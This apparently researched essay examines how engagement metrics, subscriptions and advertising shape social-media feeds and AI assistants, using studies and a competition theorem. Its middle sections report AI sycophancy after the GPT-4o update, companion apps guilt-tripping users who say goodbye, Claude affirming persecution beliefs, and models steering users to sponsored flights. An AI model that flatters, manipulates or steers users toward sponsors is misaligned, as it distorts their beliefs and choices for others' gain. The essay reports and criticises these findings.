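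Appealing to impulse isn't always bad, because a post that is hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of a post rises with *p*, from 2 when *p* is zero to 2.4 as *p* approaches 1. The user's benefit grows from 10 to 11 as *p* rises to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.93. Her visits get longer throughout, so the company can't tell from engagement when her benefit starts to fall.

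The model assumes that considered choice is right about what is good for her, though there are reasons to doubt even careful reflection. It also assumes that *W* stays fixed, which the research on TikTok and Instagram suggests is too optimistic. At a *p* of 0.95, a visit would be worth −9 to her and she would quit. But if her friends all move to the app and her time away from it becomes worth half as much, the same visit is worth 5.5, so she stays, and the company's figures hold up because her life without the app has got worse.

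Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that platforms combine engagement with at least a little information of another kind. The simplest way to get such information is to ask users whether they wanted to see a post.

### What users thought of Twitter's choices

Milli and colleagues collected such answers from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow. Users then read all the tweets in random order and rated how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

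The writers' anger was rated 0.47 standard deviations higher in the tweets Twitter selected than in the recent tweets. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 moves a typical tweet from the middle to about the 68th percentile. Twitter's selection was also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading it, people felt worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

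Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking made readers feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, which were all the emotions the survey asked about. They had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, since a company should want people to come back to its platform.

People wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is about the difference between the 50th and the 52nd percentile. For political tweets, they wanted the algorithm's selection less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore weak evidence of what people wanted in general, and misleading about politics.

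The obvious remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had rated. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it dropped tweets from readers' political opponents and tweets that attacked readers' own side. Attacks on their opponents remained about as common as in Twitter's feed. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore be more pleasant but show them less of what the other side thinks.

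When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring those less hostile to opponents, the simulated feed contained much less of this hostility and didn't increase people's exposure to their own side. Many tweets were tied because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so the researchers could often do this without overriding anyone's preferences. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected. Readers might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if more were available.

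The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the researchers looked at each feed only briefly. The researchers also point out that people choose whom to follow partly based on what an algorithm has shown them. The algorithm had therefore already influenced the recent tweets, so the comparison may miss some of its effect.

### Feeds that people design for themselves

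Asking about every post is tedious, so a company might instead ask people which values they want their feed to reflect. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for X. It uses 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If a user sets caring to 1 and power to −1, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for power gets a total of 3.

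In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value that mattered to them. They identified the value-ranked feed 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weight of each value. Those who adjusted one slider recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, but the rate fell to about 62 per cent for those who adjusted several, because different values favour different posts.

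For the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the order of the value-ranked feed was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). X's feeds emphasized pleasure and novelty most, while people's own settings brought up more posts about caring for others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values people want to see.

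That conclusion goes a little too far. Every post in the experiment had already passed X's engagement filter, and correlations usually shrink within a filtered group. Height, for example, matters a great deal in basketball but much less among professionals. The researchers also asked people whether they could recognise the feed they had designed, not whether they enjoyed it or were glad a month later that they had used it.

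Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared the news that people aged 18 to 24 react to with the news they say they want. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but in the first task they had reacted to both about equally often.

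The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had reacted to low-quality news but given it at most one coin. Each picked an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. These feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were. One participant called the engagement ranking a "war zone", and most found their own feeds more satisfying.

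Kim and colleagues excluded people who showed no gap between what they reacted to and what they wanted, so the interviews can't show how common the gap is. Participants also had to name the values that should guide the feed before they built it, which probably encouraged them to live up to those values. Even so, four of the 20 produced something close to an engagement-driven feed. Two did so on purpose, one reasoning that a company would want to keep people on its website. The other two show that asking people for their values doesn't help much if they lack the knowledge to act on them. They wanted an educational feed but couldn't tell which news sources were reliable.

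The participants' feeds contained about as much of a political mix as the engagement ranking, whereas Milli and colleagues' simulation removed posts from people's political opponents. This may be partly because the researchers had politically balanced the small pool of posts. Another likely reason is that the participants were choosing for somebody else. A person may think that a young conservative ought to hear from liberals and still prefer not to hear from conservatives herself. If so, a company will get different answers depending on whether it asks people what a feed should contain or what they want to see.

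### Six months with a different feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested how living with a changed feed affects people, which none of the studies above shows. The experiment involved 9,386 American adults and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual order. They chose three of the rankings through a competition and the other two themselves.

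| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No clear change |
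| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | No clear change |
| Add News | Added news on topics the person followed, from 95 credible sources with a range of politics | −0.044 |

The researchers measured polarisation by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends from each. Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over four decades, so Stray and colleagues describe the change as reversing about two and a half years of polarisation.

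That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is. On a bell curve, 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Part of the narrowing also came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which some would not consider an improvement. The result only just met the usual standard of statistical significance, and the researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, so chance is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a single test.

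However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and people's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues had narrowed the gap in warmth by a similar amount, 2.1 points. The effect is probably real but small. Large experiments with Meta that brought back chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer like-minded sources had found no effect on polarisation, so what replaces the usual feed seems to matter.

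A platform that adopted such a ranking for everyone might achieve more than the extension did. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones, and it couldn't change what other people posted. Stray and colleagues expect that writers and politicians would post more constructively if constructive posts reached more people, which is plausible, though this experiment couldn't test it.

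The effect on use differed between platforms. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but about 19 more on X. If X's ranking had already maximized the time people spent there, outsiders trying to make politics less hostile shouldn't have been able to increase it. Stray and colleagues infer that we can't assume every platform has reached the point where any gain for society hurts the business. X seems to have had some room to improve both. The Facebook result looks more like the trade-off in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

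This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade a company to change its feed, but time spent on a platform isn't the same as revenue. The experiment didn't measure which ads people saw or whether they bought anything, which are what advertisers care about. The Diverse Approval ranking also reduced the time people spent on X, so the result doesn't hold for every feed that might count as healthier.

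People who got the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). Two of the rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, accounted for most of this (0.068 and 0.064). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that bad news is depressing, contradiction is unpleasant, and the added posts may have crowded out ones people cared about. The ranking that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation without a significant fall in reported experience.

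The researchers found no effect on well-being, which they measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested and had found their daily lives interesting. They also found no effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds included extra news. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although those who dropped out resembled those who stayed. The study could have missed a small benefit to well-being, but using a feed designed with better intentions on a desktop computer for six months evidently didn't change people's lives much.

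Add News is the hardest case for a company that wants to do the right thing. It reduced polarisation more than any other ranking, but it left people less satisfied, and it seems to have increased time spent on X and reduced it on Facebook. If the companies went by time spent, X would adopt it and Facebook would reject it, while both would reject it if they went by reported satisfaction. A public that wanted less political hostility might require both to adopt it. None of these targets has much to do with what the woman who wanted dinner with a friend was looking for.

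Making Add News an optional setting wouldn't resolve the conflict. If a user switched it on, she alone would have the less enjoyable feed, while most of the benefit of calmer politics would go to other people. She might reasonably leave it off and still vote for a rule that switched it on for everyone.

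## How revenue shapes AI assistants

A feed makes money only while people look at it, but the provider of an AI assistant can also charge for its answers. This should tie revenue more closely to what users value, since users can stop paying when the assistant doesn't help them. Whether it does depends on what the provider is paid for.

### What each way of charging rewards

According to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT's provider, OpenAI, has four main sources of income: consumer subscriptions, business products, usage-based fees from developers, and advertising.

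Suppose one person sends a chatbot 30 messages a month, gets the answers she needs and closes the app. Another sends 1,500, mostly for company. If every message costs the provider one cent to answer, its monthly profit from each of them depends on how it charges:

| How the provider charges | Profit from 30 messages | Profit from 1,500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $20 a month | $19.70 | $5.00 |
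| Usage fee of 2 cents a message | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| Ads that bring in 1.5 cents a message | $0.15 | $7.50 |
| Ads that bring in 0.5 cents a message | −$0.15 | −$7.50 |

With a subscription, the provider should prefer the lighter user, much as a gym makes the most money from members who rarely come, but only if she keeps renewing. If she runs out of questions and cancels after three months, she brings in $59.10, while the heavy user who stays for 18 months brings in $90. Subscriptions therefore reward providers for making a product hard to give up, and habit can keep people subscribed as well as good answers can.

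Usage fees give AI companies an incentive to produce long answers and extra steps. The customers who pay these fees are mostly developers, who see the bill and can test whether a cheaper model would do the job, so they are better placed than most people to notice padding. But a developer's own app may run on subscriptions or ads, which exposes its users to the incentives created by those sources of revenue.

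When a business buys an AI assistant, the employer pays and the employees use it. A company that loses money on bad advice has a reason to demand accuracy, and it gains nothing when staff spend hours chatting with the assistant. But the provider has to please whoever signs the contract, and that person may like an assistant that reports how quickly each employee works.

Advertising makes heavy use profitable only once the average message brings in more than it costs. It also favors conversations that can lead to a purchase. Most ChatGPT ad campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, so a question about mattresses is worth more to the company than an hour of personal conversation. No advertiser will pay for the chatbot to tell someone that her old mattress is fine, though she may be delighted to hear it.

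### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Revenue mostly affects a model indirectly, through the signs of user satisfaction that developers use to train and test it. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on misleading signs of satisfaction when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

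A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals, which score its answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and chooses how much each signal counts. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

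Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main training signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for two-fifths, the flattering one does, 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer can come out ahead even if the developers don't want flattery and keep everything that discourages it.

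Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn.

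OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testers more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would block a release over problems with honesty or personality, even when the metrics look good. These changes are sensible. OpenAI's first account also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to get right because a user who has come to depend on flattery may say for years that she is satisfied.

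Neither account mentions revenue, and a provider with no interest in money could have made the same mistake. The episode is better evidence that approval is a poor proxy than that pursuing revenue makes models worse. Still, a company that needs subscribers will find it hard to withhold a model that people like.

### Dependence, goodbyes and thumbs

Dependence develops more slowly than flattery, so a weekend of complaints won't reveal it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, describes a four-week randomised trial that researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran in 2025. The 981 participants used ChatGPT daily, either by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. Within each of these groups, some people discussed personal topics, some discussed impersonal ones and others discussed whatever they liked. In total, participants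 exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

At first, people who used voice seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

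The link between heavy use and loneliness matters most for the question of revenue, but it is the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers assigned voice and topic at random, but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Even so, a provider that treats heavy use as a sign of success may be counting people who are doing badly as successes.

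The evidence of manipulation is stronger for companion apps, which sell conversation with a simulated friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulse and considered choice, a user at this point has had enough, and only impulse can keep her there. In roughly two in five of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with one of six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something she would miss, or writing as though the character were holding her back.

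The researchers then tested these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as a neutral farewell did. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to leave the app for good, so whether a company considers them successful may depend on whether it counts messages or next year's subscribers. One of the six apps, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, which suggests that companion apps don't have to rely on them.

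*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a general-purpose assistant. Severe cases that could lead a user to believe something false occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. For cases that could lead her to make value judgements that weren't really her own, the rate was one in 2,100, and for cases that could lead her to act against her values, it was one in 6,000. At a million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 770 cases daily. Claude told some users they were right to think people were persecuting them. For others, it wrote complete messages to a partner, which they apparently sent word for word.

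Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations that a classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on a script or verdict from Claude, but stayed high when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. If a developer trains a model on these ratings, a user who regrets sending a message can discourage the behavior that led to it, but a user who still falsely believes they are being persecuted will reinforce it. The classifier judged potential harm from transcripts alone, without tracking what happened to users afterwards, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations belong to Anthropic and its users.

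### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had extended them to more than 40 countries by the end of August. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads appear only for logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. More expensive plans have no ads, and Free users can opt out in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom its systems predict to be, and it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

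In the American test, ChatGPT could choose ads based on a user's past chats as well as the current one, but the rules differ elsewhere. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland won't get personalised ads at first, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which ChatGPT asks permission before personalising ads. Users who decline still get ads based on the topic of their current chat.

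On 21 October 2026, the OpenAI engineers Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam described in a technical post how the system picks an ad. A language model called the orchestrator works out from the conversation what the user is trying to do, then writes search queries for suitable ads. If a user asks about a trip to Yosemite and later about a brand's new shoes, the model may search for hiking shoes, even though the user never connected the two. The system filters and scores the ads it finds and enters the best ones in an auction. It can also show no ad, which the engineers count as a success.

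OpenAI told the trade publication AdExchanger that it trained the orchestrator to check whether an ad would be useful to the user before considering what it is worth to the advertiser. For example, a rental-car ad should fail the first check if the user has said she will drive her own car. The auction is close to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid. If two shops bid $3 and $2, the first wins and pays about $2, so neither gains by bidding less than a click is worth to it. But the higher bidder can lose if OpenAI considers the other ad more relevant.

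Passing over the higher bid may serve the user and also earn OpenAI more money. Suppose advertisers paid their bids for each click. A $3 ad that one viewer in 100 clicks would earn OpenAI 3 cents each time it appeared, and a $2 ad that two in 100 click would earn 4 cents. OpenAI also judges what suits a user partly by predicting clicks and purchases, which brings back the problems of revealed preference. Putting the user first loses the company money only when the user's interests conflict with revenue, for instance when an advertiser would pay well but the user would be better off with no ad. Only OpenAI can count how often it gives up revenue in such cases.

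The orchestrator runs separately from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Other models enforce the rules on sensitive topics, and they have to distinguish a person describing her own mental illness, who should see no ads, from one reading about mental illness in general, who may see them. Ads may also be unrelated to the current conversation. Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's ads product, told AdExchanger that someone who showed interest in a pair of hiking shoes might see an ad for a discount on them days later, while asking for help with a work email.

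### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether an ad in ChatGPT has a label, and researchers have also checked this on a large scale. Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and Ro Encarnación ran more than 127,000 conversations using 91 simulated accounts that represented people of different incomes and races. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers and found them clearly separate from the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Brookings, 2026), a later article by Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, discusses who sees the ads.

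The audit also found that accounts representing poorer people were more likely to get ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so an account with an income $50,000 higher than another's would have about 36 per cent of its odds. The audit couldn't explain the pattern, which might come from advertisers' targeting or from differences in what the accounts talked about. It found no significant link with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

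Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* examined the data that ChatGPT sent to the phones of people who had agreed to take part. The ads arrived as separate items in the same stream as the answer. A user planning a trip to Beijing got an ad for Chinese food delivery, which was probably little help in planning the trip, though OpenAI may have improved its matching since. Code on some advertisers' websites also sent OpenAI data on which products people viewed, and could link those views to an ad for 30 days after a click.

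OpenAI's most important promise, that ads don't influence answers, is hard to check. Delivering ads separately from answers doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, points out that users can't see the training data or process, so they couldn't tell if a model had learned to favour one product slightly. Researchers could compare answers before and after a company starts advertising. They would probably catch a large bias, but a small one would be difficult to distinguish from the ordinary variation in a chatbot's answers.

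Chatbots can favour sponsors if an operator wants them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, after mild prompting by the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. A short request for a table stopped such steering in twelve models. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment in which people struggled to detect ads embedded in a chatbot's answers and rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly. There is no evidence that OpenAI steers ChatGPT's answers like this, but good user ratings wouldn't rule it out.

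OpenAI's privacy promises are narrower than they may sound. OpenAI doesn't give advertisers access to anyone's conversations. But the news site 404 Media bought ads to test the system and found that an advertiser can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs to reach particular ChatGPT users. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that such targeting requires at least 25,000 matches and that advertisers can't see who matched. Whether this is the "narrow" targeting OpenAI had promised to prevent is debatable.

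Privacy also makes ads harder to check. OpenAI doesn't plan to show advertisers the prompts behind their ads, which protects users but prevents advertisers from seeing which conversations their ads appeared in. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that the company is running trials with two verification firms, DoubleVerify and IAS. These trials aim to keep ads out of unsuitable conversations, but they don't test whether the answers favour advertisers.

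### Free access and gradual drift

Ads could pay for a tutor even for the eleventh person in the market for computing time, who had no income. This is a strong argument for ads, and it applies to most of ChatGPT's users. Digiday's *OpenAI is building the ad tech stack it's currently borrowing* reported that ChatGPT had about 910 million weekly users, around 95 per cent of whom didn't pay, and forecast that OpenAI would burn through roughly $15 billion in cash in 2026. Benji Shomair, who runs monetisation at OpenAI, argues that bringing AI to everyone "actually requires" an ad business. In AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, he ranks the company's priorities as user trust, then user value, then advertiser value.

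Without using ads, an AI company can still serve people who can't pay if paying customers subsidise them or a state buys access for its schools. Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans* notes that Anthropic has decided to keep Claude free of ads. This is easier for a company with fewer free users. The ads in an ad-funded tutor also take up the user's attention, and sometimes lead her to buy things she wouldn't otherwise have bought. But many people would accept this, and anyone who objects can choose fewer messages instead of ads.

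Critics worry more about what the ads may become. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places possible formats on a range from obvious to hidden, with OpenAI's labelled boxes at the obvious end. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* argues that the AI industry is now following social media in making money from people's attention. Earlier platforms also made promises. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* recalls that Facebook settled with American regulators over its privacy promises in 2011, and that a quiz app later harvested data on up to 87 million people.

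OpenAI has a financial reason to push further. In August 2026 its ads were earning at an annual rate of $1 billion, and it reportedly aims for $100 billion in 2030. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that would mean raising annual ad revenue per user from about 80 cents to about $83. Advertisers may already be overpaying. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that a click is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser at Google's rate of return, while one known account paid $1.72. One account is weak evidence, but if the gap is typical, OpenAI will have to lower its prices or make the ads more effective.

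OpenAI's ads have already changed. In September the company introduced Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with a brand's own agent. The brand decides what information the agent draws on, as AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* explains. In October OpenAI announced a test of ads beside the images ChatGPT generates. It also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

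None of these steps breaks OpenAI's promise about answers, but a gradual drift would consist of steps like these, each acceptable by the company's own measures. OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, and in August that those measures remained strong. The GPT-4o update also had good metrics. Trust surveys can show whether ads annoy people, but they don't measure whether people bought products they didn't need.

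## Whether competition among AI providers serves users

A ChatGPT user who dislikes the ads can switch to Claude, which has none. If enough people switched, OpenAI would lose money by putting advertisers first, and competition might protect users better than a promise to put them first. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, competition serves a user about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would, even if no provider's goals quite match the user's.

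### A doctor and her self-interested advisers

In their model, a user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't know. For example, a doctor has to prescribe a drug without being sure which one suits her patient. She has some information from examining the patient, and the AI models have other information from their data. Each provider has its own utility function, which depends on the facts and on the action she chooses.

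The providers move first, each committing to a conversation rule that determines how its model will reply to anything the doctor might write. This represents training and releasing a model that the provider can't easily change afterward. The doctor then finds out what the models are like, decides how to question them, and prescribes whatever looks best given what she learns. The providers foresee this when they choose their rules. Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria of this game, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule.

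The providers in this model care about what the doctor does, not whether she picks their chatbot. A drug company that sponsors a medical chatbot profits when she prescribes its drug, even if a rival's chatbot recommended it. This assumption is realistic for drug companies but less so for a company that sells subscriptions.

### The weighted-average condition

The main assumption is that the providers' biases roughly cancel out. There must be weights *w*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*

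$$\left| \sum_i w_i\, U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here *U* is a provider's utility, *u* is the user's, and ε is the largest remaining error. The constant doesn't affect which action is best. The weights must exist, but nobody has to know them.

Suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug B 0.5. Each drug's maker runs a chatbot and adds 0.2 to the value of its own drug.

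| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Maker of A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Maker of B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two makers | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The average equals the patient's utility plus 0.1, so the condition holds exactly, even though the maker of B would rather sell her the worse drug.

Now add an equal number of patients for whom the two drugs' values are reversed, and suppose only the chatbots can tell the two groups apart. If the doctor uses a chatbot that always recommends A, her patients and the maker of B each get 0.55 on average. If the maker of B instead released a chatbot that recommends the right drug for each patient, the doctor would switch to it, her patients would get 0.6, and the maker of B would get 0.7. The maker of A has the same reason to offer an honest chatbot if the doctor is using one that always recommends B. Honest advice is therefore the only stable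 outcome, even though each company would most like the doctor to prescribe its own drug to everyone.

This works only if both companies take part. If the maker of A has the only chatbot, it can always recommend A, and the patients are stuck at 0.55.

### What the theorems guarantee

Collina and colleagues compare the user's position with what she could achieve from a single, perfectly aligned provider. They prove three results, all of which rely on the weighted-average condition.

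In the simplest one, she consults every model before acting. If she could learn which action is best from a perfectly aligned model, she does at most 2ε worse in every equilibrium than she would with that model.

Another result covers a user who learns only roughly how good each action is. It assumes that she reports her beliefs honestly in each round of conversation, then picks better actions more often than worse ones, following the exponential formula AI researchers use to infer preferences from behaviour. It also assumes that her information and the models' overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. Under these assumptions, she does nearly as well as anyone could with all the information. However, with ten possible actions, the proof needs about 600 trillion rounds to guarantee that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth 95 per cent of the time. Real conversations probably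 get there much sooner, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The most useful result concerns a user who tries all the models and then uses only the best one, like an employer who signs a contract with one provider. She also gets within 2ε of what an aligned provider would give her, with no further assumptions about what each party knows.

The proof supposes that she gets less than that in equilibrium. Any provider could then release the model that a perfectly aligned company would have built, and she would switch to it. Since none does, every provider must like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. Any weighted average of the providers' utilities must therefore be at least as high under the present outcome. One such average is nearly the same as her own utility, so the present outcome can't be much worse for her than the aligned one.

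Advisers with opposite biases also have to respond to each other for their competition to serve the user. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, the judge wants correct verdicts, and her utility equals the sum of the two lawyers' utilities. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge can then do no better than acquit everyone he calls innocent, so she gets a third of her verdicts wrong. A prosecutor who knew what the defence lawyer was doing would have a reason to reveal information.

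Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibrium is a strong assumption. An equilibrium can be computationally hard to find even in simpler games, and the user has to draw the right conclusions from all of the models' output. The theory also assumes that providers commit in advance, which might not fit models that change as they interact with people.

### A bias that every provider shares

The weighted-average condition fails when all the providers are biased in the same direction. Suppose a brief answer is worth 0.6 to a user and a prolonged one 0.5, but every provider adds 0.2 to the value of the prolonged answer. Every provider's utilities are then 0.6 for the brief answer and 0.7 for the prolonged one, and any weighted average across providers is the same. The prolonged answer therefore ranks first whatever the weights, and adding more providers with the same bias does not change that.

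The best available constant leaves an error of 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees her at least 0.4 (0.6 − 0.2), which is less than she would get from the prolonged answer she was trying to avoid. If every provider offers only prolonged answers, none has a reason to change, because a provider that offered brief ones would attract her but get 0.6 instead of 0.7.

Sycophancy may be a shared bias of this kind, because companies that train on users' ratings face the same temptation to flatter. But the harm depends on the setting. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to a sycophantic chatbot made the average participant's behaviour less polarised.

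### Do different models' errors cancel out?

Collina and colleagues also describe how the condition might arise by accident. Suppose every company tries to align its model with the user and misses in a random direction. The average of many such models will be close to the user's utility. With ten actions and ten states of the world, 415 models are enough, by their formula, to reduce the error to 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. That is a cautious estimate, but the market has far fewer leading providers, and the calculation assumes that their errors are independent. Companies that train on similar internet text are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

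The researchers tested whether mixtures of models fit people better than single models do. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Whose judgements the models had to match | The models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, 1,000 moral scenarios | GPT-4.1 mini, told to judge like an ordinary person | The same model with 100 rewordings of that instruction | The best mixture had about 52% less error than the best single version |
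| MovieLens, film ratings | The average rating from real viewers | A language model with 100 versions of an instruction to rate films like an average viewer | About 75% less error |
| OpinionQA, American opinion surveys | Individual survey respondents, 50 per set of questions | Nine language models | The best mixture consistently beat the best single model |

Error here means the average squared difference. The researchers tested each mixture on questions they hadn't used to choose its weights. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. Someone who asks several chatbots and averages their answers may therefore gain little. In the theorem, competition among providers makes it unnecessary for her to find the right weights.

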